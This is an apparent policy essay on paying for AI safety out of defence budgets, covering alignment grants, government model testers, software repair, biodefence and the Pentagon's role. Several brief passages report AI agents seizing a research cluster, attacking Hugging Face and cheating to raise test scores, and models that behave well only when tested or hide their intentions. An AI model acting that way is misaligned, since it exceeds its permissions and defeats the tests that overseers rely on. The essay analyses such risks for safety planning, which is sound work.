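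Another approach is to make developers do the work. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A company that spent $12 billion a year on AI research would owe at least $4 billion, about twice what the world is on course to spend on AI safety in 2026. Governments would not have to raise that money or take it from their air forces. But a company that decided for itself what counted as safety spending could include training that mainly makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, and a laboratory's safety budget doesn't repair a hospital's computers when criminals attack them.

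Their appeal to public funders would also apply to the Pentagon. The Department of War wants $2.2 billion for advanced AI research in 2027, and a third of that is about $730 million. Redirecting that third would take money from planned military spending, but it would amount to less than 0.1% of the Pentagon's 2026 budget and wouldn't reduce the interceptor stockpile.

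## What could the money buy, and how fast could it be used?

The $730 million that the Pentagon could take from its AI research budget is more than eight times the annual funding of Britain's AI Security Institute. Whether it would protect anyone depends on what the government bought with it. Some kinds of defence against AI have a known price and a record of working, but nobody seems to have published either for other kinds.

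### Alignment research

Alignment research is the most direct answer to loss of control. AI companies do much of it, and public programmes are small. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that the Alignment Project, led by the AI Security Institute, has over £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. This funding supports 60 projects in eight countries, an average of at most about £450,000 each, or roughly a seventh of the price of a Patriot interceptor. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research, set aside £59 million in 2024 for Safeguarded AI, which funds research on mathematical guarantees of how an AI system will behave.

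Greenberg, a reporter for the technology site Digit, quotes Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, as saying that progress on alignment is "not happening fast enough". (This is the same Irving who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%.)

There is some evidence that the research works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to correct ten known faults in a model. The faults included deception, flattery of users and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The best methods reduced the faults significantly and left the model's general ability largely intact. The improvement also persisted on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

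Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. A system that behaved well only because it recognised a test might pass every test that Chen and colleagues used. People who worry about superintelligence fear this kind of fault most, and nobody knows what it would cost to rule it out.

### Government testers

Testing institutes measure how well a model can hack, help someone make a weapon or evade its operators' controls. They mainly help guard against misuse and loss of control, though tests of Chinese models also show what a rival state can do. Britain spends far more on this than America, whose equivalent body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

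| | Britain | America |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10–15 million |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | Less than a third of Britain's total |
| Possible increase | An extra £120 million, over an unstated period | $28 million a year in the White House's 2027 request |

The British funding and staff figures come from the AI Security Institute, on a page that predates the extra money. The American total depends on what is counted. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan and puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give a starting figure of $11 million. They work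 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent, which would lose about $115 million of its laboratory funding under the same 2027 request. By any of these counts, a year of American testing costs about as much as one THAAD interceptor.

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. But evaluations protect people only if someone acts on them. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested a powerful Anthropic model days before the government took it offline, and that its findings had little influence on the decision. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. A bigger budget wouldn't solve these problems.

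The British testers have a better record than their American counterparts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on recent models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. But the British testers need permission from others. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration blocked testers outside America from seeing leading American models for a time, and that the British institute had resumed its tests by October.

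### Protecting models from theft

Security at AI companies guards against misuse and rival states, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The same security measures might slow an AI system that tried to copy itself elsewhere. Companies pay for this security now, but none seems to publish what it spends.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish well-defined security tasks from open-ended ones. Engineers can patch known flaws in a developer's computers and check that the patches work. Stopping an employee from leaking a model, or tightening security without slowing everyone's work, is harder, and each fix can create new problems. A 2024 RAND study listed 38 ways to steal model weights and concluded that companies would need help from national-security agencies to keep out the most capable states.

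OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of its research clusters in July, so even a leading company has a lot to fix in its security. But better security would not limit access to the models that companies give away. Since these open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, preventing theft would mostly delay the spread of similar capabilities.

### Software and infrastructure

Repairing weak software protects hospitals, banks and power grids from criminals, foreign spies and runaway agents. The need is growing. Britain's security minister said in April that the National Cyber Security Centre had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in the past year, more than double the number in the year before (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*). On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical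 flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use (AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Nobody had reported a successful attack through the flaws when Eastern Eye published *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

The best results so far come from using AI to find flaws before attackers do. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a two-year contest with $29.5 million in prizes for systems that repair software automatically. In the final round in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43, at an average cost of around $150 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Several teams then released their systems free of charge, so civilian organisations such as water companies can use tools that the military helped fund.

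Two British pilot schemes have used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also says a central monitoring service has helped cut the time taken to repair known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, which gives attackers less time to exploit them. That figure is the government's own, and faster repairs don't prove there were fewer break-ins.

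HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises £70 million for a centre to look for weaknesses across the economy and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents for defence. In Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), James Mackay rightly points out that neither will stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller, though he has a commercial interest because his company trains staff to resist such tricks.

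MeriTalk reports that the White House, by contrast, wants to cut $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and has lost nearly 1,000 staff since January 2025. If Congress agreed to the cut, the Pentagon's $730 million would do little more than offset it.

### Biological defences

Misuse of AI could kill the most people through biological attacks, and most of the defences are familiar. Laboratories watch for new outbreaks, drug companies develop vaccines and treatments, and firms that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus.

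These order checks are cheap but patchy. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. In 2025 Microsoft scientists showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. So this defence can keep up with AI if someone pays to update it and suppliers use it.

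Britain's new biosecurity money totals £165 million, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million is for surveillance and medical countermeasures. The government has said little about what the laboratory will do day to day. OpenAI and Anthropic will also contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models, though the credits probably cost the companies much less to provide than their face value.

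### Checking agreements and preparing for emergencies

A treaty to limit AI development could reduce the danger from both rival states and loss of control, but only if each country could check that the others were keeping to it. Some of the tools for checking this look feasible. Gan cites research suggesting that chip monitoring could verify rules on large training runs, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or just using one. Hendrycks and colleagues think adding location tracking to AI chips is technically fairly simple, but that proving a country has scrapped its old chips is harder.

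No one seems to have published a price for a full AI verification system. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends about €150 million a year on checking that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, which suggests that inspections need not be expensive by military standards. AI may be harder to inspect, though, because models can be copied, unlike uranium. Narayan has mentioned AI verification as something Britain might develop, but gave no budget.

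Emergency planning helps with all three threats because it deals with what happens after protection fails. Britain's October Budget provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond when AI agents go rogue. The government thinks such incidents could spread faster and further than its current arrangements can handle, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*.

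The new unit has no record yet, but the incidents of 2026 suggest it could speed up responses. OpenAI first moved to shut down its tests 22 days after the security alert on 27 June, and Australia waited twelve weeks to hear about the Medicare breach. A duty officer with a telephone list and the authority to act might have shortened both delays for very little money. That officer could do little about a system that hid what it was doing or that nobody could switch off.

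### The drone-swarm argument

Money can buy vaccines and more secure hospital software, so Lee's critics are wrong to object that nobody knows how to buy any AI safety. They are largely right about controlling a superintelligence, though, and Lee answers that part of the objection with a story about a country that can't counter its enemies' drone swarms.

Lee concludes that the country should keep spending about as much as before and explore every possibility. But the country in the story starts with a large military budget, so this is an argument against cutting it. AI safety started with a small budget, and the same advice would have kept it small.

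Generals also have an easier research problem than alignment researchers. They can build their own drone swarm, test whether a laser stops it in the rain, and learn from each failure about the weapon they will face. Alignment researchers can experiment only on today's agents, so they can't be sure that a method that works now will work on a superintelligence.

The story does show that not knowing what will work is a reason to try many things cheaply. Suppose the generals have a list of independent ideas, each with a 5% chance of working and each costing $20 million to test. Testing ten costs $200 million and gives a 40% chance that at least one works. Testing twenty raises the chance to 64%, and testing thirty raises it to 79%. If they instead spent $10 billion equipping the army with a single untested idea, they would have a 5% chance of protection.

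The right research budget in this example depends on how many ideas are worth testing and what each test costs, not on the size of the army's budget. Even a thousand projects at the Alignment Project's average grant would cost about £450 million. Some experiments need far more computing power than such a grant would buy, so the true cost could be several times higher, but that still supports a budget of hundreds of millions or a few billion rather than $100 billion. If tests showed that one of the ideas worked, putting it into practice might justify a much larger sum.

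Lee also pointed out that the first biologists' work was worth doing even though they had no idea what modern medicine would look like. But that work cost very little, and modern medicine took centuries to arrive.

### People, chips and automated researchers

A shortage of qualified people is probably the main limit on how much new money AI safety can use well in a given time, which economists call its absorptive capacity. A new American institute with $730 million would need over 800 specialists to match the British institute's ratio of money to technical staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because they can easily earn more at private companies. He wants experts to join government for short "tours of duty" (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director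 tells lawmakers*).

At the same hearing, Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the Frontier Act, said that the American centre would eventually need about $100 million a year. He had earlier proposed that sum in an amendment to a bill that offers $20 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what the centre would need. The centre isn't ready for a billion dollars if its main supporter in Congress can't say how it would use $100 million.

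Where new staff come from also matters. A government that hires an engineer who was making models more powerful gains a tester and slightly slows the AI race. If it hires from a university's safety group, it may only be paying more for the same safety work.

Money can be spent much faster on computing power than on recruitment. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing equipment, which it shares with other researchers. But chips are scarce, so a government that bought a large amount of computing power quickly would be outbidding someone else. Gan quotes Anthropic as saying that its demand for computing power has historically exceeded what it could get. A pledge of computing power also doesn't guarantee delivery. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to the alignment of superintelligence, and it disbanded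 the team responsible less than a year later.

AI systems that do safety research could ease the shortage of specialists. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agents did no better when people supplied their starting ideas, which suggests that they may not need an experienced researcher to guide them. If so, a government that can't hire 800 specialists could hire far fewer and pay for computing time instead. Chen works in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI models, so independent replication would be useful.

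Even then, somebody has to notice a new fault and design a fair test for it before agents can start working on a fix. The agents may also cheat, because they work towards a score. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while pursuing a test score. Chen and colleagues guarded against cheating by checking the results on tests the agents were not targeting. A government that relied on such agents would need many more of these checks, and the people who design them are already scarce.

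One reason to start spending before the field has grown is that, in Gan's model, safety knowledge a company gains early protects it through all the later, more dangerous stages. A dollar's worth of computing power therefore does more good at the start. The whole dangerous period in his main scenario lasts only 18 months at full speed, so a ministry that took two years to recruit its staff would miss it.

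Britain's October package gives a rough idea of what a government can find to buy now. It comes to about £480 million if, as seems likely, the Budget's £154 million for cyber defences includes the two schemes described above. If America matched the package in proportion to its economy, it would spend about $4.7 billion, less than half of the $10 billion that a 1% transfer would provide. Of this $4.7 billion, about $1.2 billion would go to government testers, twelve times what Obernolte thinks they need in a year. America could therefore probably spend a few billion dollars soon, mostly on software repair and biology. A 10% transfer would require programmes that nobody has yet designed.

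### When money makes things worse

Some of any large sum would pay for useless work. When money arrives faster than good proposals, funders accept weaker ones, and researchers start to relabel their existing work as safety research. This wastes money, but it makes AI more dangerous only if the work also helps companies build more powerful systems.

Lee answers that second worry by arguing that an extra $1 billion matters far more to safety work than to capability work. About $2 billion a year goes to safety and $200 billion, Lee's lowest figure, goes to capabilities. If each received another $1 billion, the ratio of capability to safety spending would fall from 100:1 to 67:1.

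This is a good answer if money drives progress on both sides, but a useful idea can cost much less than it is worth. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI on people's judgements about which of two results was better. The method later helped turn clumsy language models into ChatGPT, which set off the present race. Suppose an extra billion has a one in ten chance of producing a discovery like this, which would raise the danger by 18%, and otherwise lowers the danger by 2%. The two effects then cancel out on average. The proportions Lee cites can't show whether the true chance is one in ten or one in a thousand.

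A public budget can also mix the two aims openly. The White House wants a $17 million increase for the testing centre. According to Gates and Szakal, the first purpose of the increase is to accelerate AI innovation and America's "technological and marketplace dominance", followed by testing for cyber and biological threats.

Some purchases are much more likely than others to speed up AI development. Vaccines and repaired hospital networks don't make AI systems more powerful, but alignment research sometimes does, and so can tests that show a developer exactly where its model is weak. A government worried about this risk can still spend freely on purchases such as vaccines and network repairs, and it could make grants for alignment research conditional on an outside review of whether the results would help build stronger models.

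### What is worth buying in any case

A minister who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely could still support some of these purchases for other reasons.

| Purchase | Benefit if catastrophic risk is negligible | What would be wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Fewer ordinary break-ins | Very little |
| Biological defences | Better protection against natural outbreaks | Defences against AI-designed threats only |
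| Emergency planning | Faster response to ordinary cyberattacks | Plans for systems that nobody can stop |
| Protection from theft | Safer trade secrets, mostly for the companies | Defences beyond what the companies would want |
| Government testing | Fewer faults in products that people use | Tests for abilities that never appear |
| Alignment research | More reliable chatbots and agents | Work on controlling superintelligence |
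| Checks on agreements | Less smuggling of chips | Nearly everything else |

Software repair and biological defences are the safest choices for someone unsure about the risk from advanced AI. They still have to be worth their price, and a health ministry should be able to justify funding a disease laboratory without mentioning AI. Companies already have reasons to prevent theft and make their products reliable, so public money is most useful when it pays for more than they would buy themselves.

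A government that bought only what would be useful whatever happens with AI would leave out much of what might prevent loss of control. About two-thirds of Britain's package goes to cyber and biological defences. These would limit the damage a runaway system could do by exploiting weak software or spreading a known disease, but they wouldn't help its developer keep control of it.

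## How could defence money reach this work, and who should spend it?

If America could usefully spend a few billion dollars on software repair and biological defences soon, it would still have to get the money out of the Pentagon. The defence secretary can't simply give it to a hospital or a testing institute, because Congress decides in great detail what military money is for. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft spending bill, allots the army $56,052,343,000 for pay and related costs.

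### Getting money through Congress

Congress normally passes two kinds of defence law each year. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and authorises programmes, while the appropriations act funds them. Congress can therefore authorise an AI programme in one law without funding it in the other.

The simplest way to pay for defence against AI would be a new line in the appropriations act, but Congress divides this spending among 12 subcommittees, each with its own ceiling. One handles the armed forces, another the civilian centre that tests AI models, and a third the agency that helps protect civilian networks. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, even civil defence gets its money from bills other than the defence bill. To move $1 billion from the armed forces to the testing centre,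 the appropriations committees would have to lower one ceiling and raise another, over the protests of the subcommittee that lost money. Putting the new work inside the defence bill is easier, so the military could end up in charge of defence against AI without anyone having decided that it should be.

According to MeriTalk, Republicans also used reconciliation to approve about $150 billion of extra defence money in the 2026 budget cycle. This procedure lets a simple majority of the Senate pass certain budget measures. But the money comes as a single sum, which suits a stockpile or a building better than a permanent staff of testers. The Senate's appropriators similarly argue that weapons programmes need steady increases rather than "one-time infusions of cash".

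A transfer moves already appropriated money from one account to another. The annual appropriations act lets the defence secretary do this up to a limit, in recent years about $6 billion or a little more, which is well under 1% of the budget. The money must go to a more urgent, unforeseen military need, and it can't go to anything Congress has refused to fund. Responding to an attack by AI agents on military networks might qualify, but a grant for alignment research probably wouldn't, since researchers have been asking for such money for years.

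Presidents can stretch these rules. In 2019 the Trump administration used them to move $2.5 billion of military money towards a wall on the Mexican border, after Congress provided much less than the president wanted. The Supreme Court let building continue during the legal challenge, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the transfer was illegal. President Biden stopped the work when he took office. Alignment research funded this way could end just as suddenly.

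Congress can also give the job to an existing agency. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the 2026 authorisation act requires the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. This is quick, but unless the centre gets more staff, its current staff will have to take time from their other work, and that won't appear in any budget table. The Pentagon can also pay a civilian agency for work it needs, so it could order tests from the civilian centre without Congress changing any ceilings.

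Assigning this work to an existing office may be the only option for now, because agencies usually can't start new programmes under a stopgap funding law. According to Legal 500, the risk that the Pentagon will spend the whole year under a stopgap has risen.

### NATO's 1.5% of GDP

NATO's members may be tempted to count this work towards their spending target. They have promised to spend 5% of GDP on defence by 2035, including up to 1.5% of GDP on broader security. NATO says this part covers protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks, civil preparedness and resilience, innovation, and strengthening the arms industry. Nearly everything a government might buy to protect its people from AI fits somewhere on that list. Repairing a hospital's software defends a network, and watching for new diseases is civil preparedness. Alignment research fits less easily and would have to count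 as innovation, but NATO gives only examples of what qualifies as broader security, whereas its definition of core defence spending is far more detailed and has rules for airfields and weather services.

A small part of the work could count towards the 3.5% for core defence. Military research qualifies even if it never produces any equipment, so a ministry could count the whole cost of research on keeping its own drones under control. Research that protected only civilians wouldn't qualify.

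But governments can fill the 1.5% with things they were already buying. In June 2025 Britain said it expected to reach 4.1% of GDP in 2027, with 2.6% for core defence and 1.5% for the broader category. It would fill that category eight years early, apparently with spending that was mostly planned anyway. For Britain, 1.5% of GDP is about $64 billion a year. Its October package of AI protection is about $640 million, or 1% of that even if it spends the whole sum in one year, so the target gives ministers almost no reason to buy more.

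Italian ministers suggested that a €13.5 billion suspension bridge to Sicily might count as defence-related spending, since troops could cross it. Matthew Whitaker, the American ambassador to NATO, objected in 2025 to allies counting bridges with no military value. Relabelled AI spending would be harder to spot, because a ministry could rename its ordinary computer-security budget and few outsiders could tell. The allies will review the spending plans in 2029. If they want the category to improve security, they could ask each government to report how much of the spending is new.

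### Paying to dismantle Soviet missiles

Defence money has gone to unusual purposes before. In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing with nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, and some American politicians feared that thieves or rogue officers would get hold of them. Les Aspin and Sam Nunn, who chaired the armed services committees of the House and the Senate, tried to put up to $1 billion of aid into that year's defence authorisation act. They dropped the plan when colleagues objected to sending money to an old enemy during a recession. Nunn then worked with Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, on a narrower plan to secure and destroy the weapons, and the Senate passed it in November by 86 votes to 8.

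The law let the Pentagon reallocate up to $400 million of its existing funds, about 0.14% of that year's defence budget. The same share of American defence spending today would be about $1.4 billion.

The transfer was an awkward way to pay because every dollar had to come from another military programme whose managers didn't want to lose it. Part of the authority expired before the Pentagon used it. Congress soon gave the programme its own budget line, and for most of the next two decades it received roughly $400 million a year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the most successful non-proliferation programmes in history. By the time its main agreement with Russia lapsed in 2013, it had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 long-range missiles, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up all the nuclear weapons they inherited.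 But the Pentagon also spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel before learning, to its embarrassment, that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites.

Nunn-Lugar is good evidence that Congress will move military money to work that reduces a danger the armed forces already exist to meet. Each missile dismantled in Russia was one that American interceptors would never have to stop. Generals could also count the missiles, and contractors knew how to destroy them. Repairing weak software is fairly similar, since engineers can count the flaws they fix. Researchers working on controlling a superintelligence have nothing comparable to count. Nunn-Lugar is also weak evidence about large transfers, because it was too small to make the navy give up any ships.

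### Breast cancer research in the army

The other precedent is the US Army's breast cancer research programme. A 1990 law capped defence and domestic spending separately and barred transfers between them, so Congress couldn't cut a weapon and give the savings to a civilian laboratory. Senator Tom Harkin wanted more money for breast cancer research. Since he couldn't easily move the money out of the defence budget, he had the army run the research. Congress provided $25 million for 1992, largely for breast cancer screening, and $210 million for 1993.

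The programme has since expanded to cover dozens of diseases, and by 2024 it had received around $20 billion. An army office in Maryland manages the grants, but outside scientists and patients help judge the proposals, and universities and hospitals do much of the research. The grants supported early work on palbociclib, now a common breast cancer drug, and trials of the prostate cancer drug enzalutamide. Companies and other funders also paid for these drugs, so nobody can say how many lives the army's share of the funding saved.

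Funding cancer research from the defence budget takes money from weapons when a ceiling on defence spending is binding. If Congress raises the total to make room, the research is new civilian spending counted as defence. The late Senator John McCain thought the research had little to do with defence. In 2016 he tried to restrict it to work that would help the armed forces, but the Senate voted against him.

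The Pentagon's medical research programme is an encouraging precedent for AI because it shows that military money can pay for open research that mostly benefits civilians, with outsiders helping to choose the projects. Its funding is fragile, though. The Pentagon doesn't usually ask for the money, so members of Congress have to add it each year. When Congress funded the government through a year-long stopgap in 2025, the programme fell from about $1.5 billion to $650 million. Alignment research also lacks the lobby that breast cancer research has, with patients in every constituency who will telephone their senator after a cut.

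### What Washington has set up so far

The government has already created several bodies to think about advanced AI, but hardly any of them has money of its own.

The 2026 authorisation act required the defence secretary to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, work out how people could override them, and find ways to defend against enemies who use them. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the second-in-command of each armed service and the Pentagon's chief financial officer. It must meet at least every three months, and the deputy secretary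 must send Congress a report, most of it public, by 31 January 2027.

The act provides no staff or budget for this work. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy officials may pass it to junior staff and treat the report as a formality. At the end of June 2026, they could find no public sign that the committee existed. Senator Jim Banks had asked the Pentagon for a briefing in March, which may help hold it accountable.

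The act requires the committee to consider the Pentagon's own AI and that of America's adversaries, but not how to protect the public if an American company loses control of a system. The committee has to estimate resources, so it could say what defence against AI would cost the armed forces. But its report is due just as the White House normally sends Congress the following year's budget, so its findings would come too late to shape most of the 2028 request. The committee closes at the end of 2027.

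The same act ordered a team to develop a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The team must finish the method by June 2027, and officials must assess the main systems by January 2028. The rule covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

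The 2027 defence authorisation act was still unfinished in mid-November. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. On 14 July, only 50 senators had voted to begin debating the Senate's version, ten short of the number needed. Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the size of the budget. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the act and the defence appropriations at the same time. If both have to wait until the proposed stopgap funding runs out in late March, the next Congress will have to start again with new bills.

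The House version would create a system for reporting AI incidents and security flaws across the Pentagon. That would supply some of the missing data on near misses, though only for military systems. The draft bills also have rules on autonomous weapons and buying AI, but none of the AI provisions that Basumallik and colleagues describe would pay for protecting civilians. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

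President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is meant to coordinate the government's work on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), which reproduces his announcement. The announcement mentions no budget, although Trump had promised to model the force on the Space Force, an armed service with its own troops and a budget of tens of billions of dollars. The new force's four leaders all have other jobs. Jay Clayton runs national intelligence, Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael is the Pentagon's technology chief and Scott Kupor manages the federal workforce. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that the force won't be a research laboratory, and quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". Clayton has influence over spending because he oversees the intelligence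 agencies' budget, but he doesn't seem to have set any of it aside for this work.

The government's new name for AI will also make it harder to track what America spends on the dangers of actual superintelligence. In September the president ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in their reports, websites and job titles, and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. A future budget line for "super intelligence" might pay for ordinary software, such as a program that orders spare parts, so readers will have to check what each line funds.

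### The case for military control

A few billion dollars would overwhelm the civilian testing centre, but the Pentagon could handle the sum without much reorganisation because it already has secure buildings, contract lawyers and thousands of scientists. Its research agency, DARPA, spends about $4 billion a year, mostly on outside researchers. DARPA hires its programme managers for only a few years at a time, which is close to the "tours of duty" that the president's science adviser wants for AI testers. Its software-repair contest shows that it can produce tools for civilians.

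Some of the work also has to be secret. To check whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know what correct advice looks like, and the government rightly doesn't publish that. A country that found a way to disable a rogue AI system might want to keep the method secret from anyone building one.

The Pentagon's influence as a customer may be its most useful asset, because using it costs so little. The 2026 authorisation act directs the department to write security standards for AI covering theft, tampering and disloyal staff, and to apply them to contractors that develop or host AI. Companies that wanted military contracts would have to protect their systems better, and they might well protect the models they sell to other customers in the same way. However, the act also directs officials to weigh the benefits of each rule against how much it would slow AI down.

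Soldiers also have their own reasons to want safe AI, since a drone that does not follow its operator's commands is ineffective as well as dangerous. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, who says responsible AI should be considered the same as "operationally effective AI".

### The case against it

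If Daniels is right, the Pentagon should be keen to check its own systems, but its record is poor. Oliverio reports the findings of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were still unfinished in April. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because staff were busy with other things.

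Meanwhile, the department has been buying and using AI very quickly. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Super Intelligence Office, said in September that up to 2 million people a week were using the department's AI platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users before the platform existed (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials are working to set up a command for autonomous warfare. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

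That view is a bad starting point for someone whose job is to find out whether an AI system is safe, though it may be sensible for someone worried about losing a war. The Pentagon's structure makes the problem worse. The responsible AI division belongs to the Super Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon moved under its research chief in 2025 to speed up the adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The research chief is now Emil Michael, who has dismissed talk of extinction as a "doom loop". If an official in that division thought a system was too dangerous to use, they would be telling people whose success depends on using it.

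Secrecy also makes safety work harder to share. If military testers find that a popular model can hide its intentions, other countries and every company that trains models in a similar way need to know. An office used to classifying its work may tell none of them. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Office's website now names only its top two officials, and that Pentagon spokesmen wouldn't say who was running Maven, its main AI system for command and intelligence. Withholding names makes it harder for Congress to know whom to question, while hiding little from China.

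Military control could also feed an arms race. Researchers may have to build models that are good at escaping their operators to learn how escapes might happen, and a rival that sees this work in a military budget could reasonably suspect a weapon. Stanley has already rejected a slowdown in AI as "unilateral disarmament". The two races Mark Beall describes, one against China and one to keep AI under control, would then share a budget, and the first has much more support in the Pentagon. But military funding doesn't have to make rivals more afraid. Nunn-Lugar used a military budget to pay for safety work in Russia, with Russian officers watching. This was possible because both governments wanted the work and could see what the money bought.

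### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best indication of how the department would treat a company that put safety conditions on its products. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and its models were already in use on classified networks. It wouldn't let the armed forces use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The talks collapsed in February 2026. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label more commonly associated with companies tied to foreign enemies, and Anthropic went to court.

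The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about authority. Voters elect a government to decide how to fight, and no general wants a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. But the department could have bought from another company, and soon did. Adding the label showed every other company that it might be penalised for refusing.

The existing rules also don't settle the question that divided them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Basumallik and colleagues explain that a commander can meet this requirement by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the directive's review for an urgent military need, as long as the Pentagon tells Congress within 30 days.

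In defence against AI, the practical damage is to trust. A testing body needs companies to show it their newest models and admit what went wrong with them. After February, a company might hesitate to reveal weaknesses to a department that is also its customer and can punish it for disagreeing. Anthropic is also among the companies that do the most safety research, so a military programme would start on bad terms with people it needed.

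### Civil control, and ways to share the work

Britain put its AI Security Institute in the science ministry. The institute publishes much of its research and doesn't buy weapons, so companies and foreign governments have less reason to fear it. It can still work with military scientists and the intelligence agencies when it needs classified information. Its record at finding weaknesses in leading models is better than the American centre's.

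But the institute still needs permission to see a company's models. Civil control doesn't guarantee openness either, since the administration has stopped the American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, from publishing its assessments. A civil body also has to compete for money with schools and hospitals, whereas a military body's funding can be protected within a much bigger budget.

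Governments can pay for this work from the defence budget and have a civilian agency do it. Since 1947 a civilian agency, now the Department of Energy, has designed and built America's nuclear warheads, and Congress counts the cost as national defence. The same arrangement could work for AI, with Congress counting a civilian testing centre's budget as defence spending and limiting the Pentagon's role to advising on threats. This would be a true reallocation if the armed forces' own budget fell by the same amount.

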